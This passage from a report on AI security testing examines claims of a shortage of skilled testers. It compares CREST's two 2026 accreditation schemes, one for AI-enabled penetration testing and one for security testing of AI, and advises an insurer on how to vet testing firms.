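Training companies often say too few people can do this work. SANS writes that qualified practitioners "are in short supply", and Hack The Box says the gap in specialised security talent is growing. In a study of Hack The Box's platform, Forrester expects demand for skilled security staff to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. Forrester also thinks such platforms help employers value current, demonstrable skills over certificates that show what a person could do at one point in time, although Hack The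 Box sells certificates too.

The claim may well be right, but these organisations have an interest in it, and SANS and Hack The Box don't support it with numbers. Useful evidence would include how long vacancies stay open, how long clients wait for a test, and how prices have changed. Surveys with numbers tend to measure something else. CREST found that 69% of penetration testing providers use AI and that 76% had increased their use over the past year, but those figures don't show how many of their staff can attack an AI system.

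The best-known early evidence is from 2020, when researchers led by Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviews took place before these courses existed and before companies put chat assistants on their websites, so they describe the field's early state. They also covered companies that owned the models and did not measure the supply of hired testers.

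Buyers also can't easily tell which firms are competent. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore non-profit, says there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and that technical testing services are in short supply. The foundation planned to start accrediting such firms by the third quarter of 2026.

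### CREST's two schemes

CREST introduced two accreditation schemes with easily confused names in the summer of 2026. The July scheme is for firms that use AI in their own testing, and the August scheme is for firms that test other companies' AI systems. Neither scheme certifies individual testers.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing (July) | Security Testing of AI (August) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question for the assessor | Does the firm use AI responsibly when it tests any kind of system? | Can the firm test a client's AI system properly? |
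| What CREST assesses | Governance, human oversight, openness with clients, and the quality of AI-assisted testing | Expertise, staff competence, methods, tools, quality controls, and the evidence behind conclusions |
| Relation to CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing | Optional addition to it | The firm must hold it or apply for it at the same time |

CREST's announcement of the July scheme (Simpson, 2026) describes two additions to its standards. Domain 7 covers how a company governs its use of AI, and Annex B covers the use of AI within a penetration test. Annex B is meant to ensure that AI enhances professional judgement while the work keeps the quality clients expect. CREST summarises the aim as testing in which AI is controlled, authorised and professionally supervised.

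CREST had no accredited firms on the day it launched its accreditation for AI-enabled pentesting, though more than 50 members had begun the process. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, said that it wanted to launch as soon as it could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. He also said that CREST can use its existing complaints and disciplinary processes against an accredited firm that breaks the rules, which it can't do with a voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to complete the process.

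The August scheme is more relevant to the insurer's problem. Tarre reports that assessors examine a provider's processes for identifying AI-specific risks and the technical skill of its staff. CREST members and other firms can both apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The scheme is for testing generative AI and systems built on language models, a description that fits the insurer's assistant but not its fraud model. In July, Simpson had described the planned scheme more broadly as "technology-agnostic", so a client with a predictive model should ask whether the firm's accreditation covers it.

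A firm accredited only under the July scheme can truthfully advertise that CREST has accredited it for AI, even if nobody has assessed its ability to test an assistant. Packetlabs, one of the first ten, sells both services and explains the difference clearly. In *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, on the firm's website, Kucinic suggests questions for clients to ask any provider that uses AI, including where their data goes, whether an AI company may train models on it, and who checks the AI's results before they reach the report. The article is marketing, but the questions are good. The insurer's test logs may contain passwords and personal data, and a tester who pastes them into a public chatbot has passed them to another company.

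Neither scheme is old enough for anyone to know whether accredited firms find more than others. The insurer can still use the August accreditation to shorten its list of candidates. Because CREST accredits the firm, the insurer should ask who would do the work and what each person has tested before. It should also ask for a past finding about a model's behaviour, with the client's details removed. If the finding gives the number of trials, the judge and the condition for closing it, the firm already does the work that the courses leave out.
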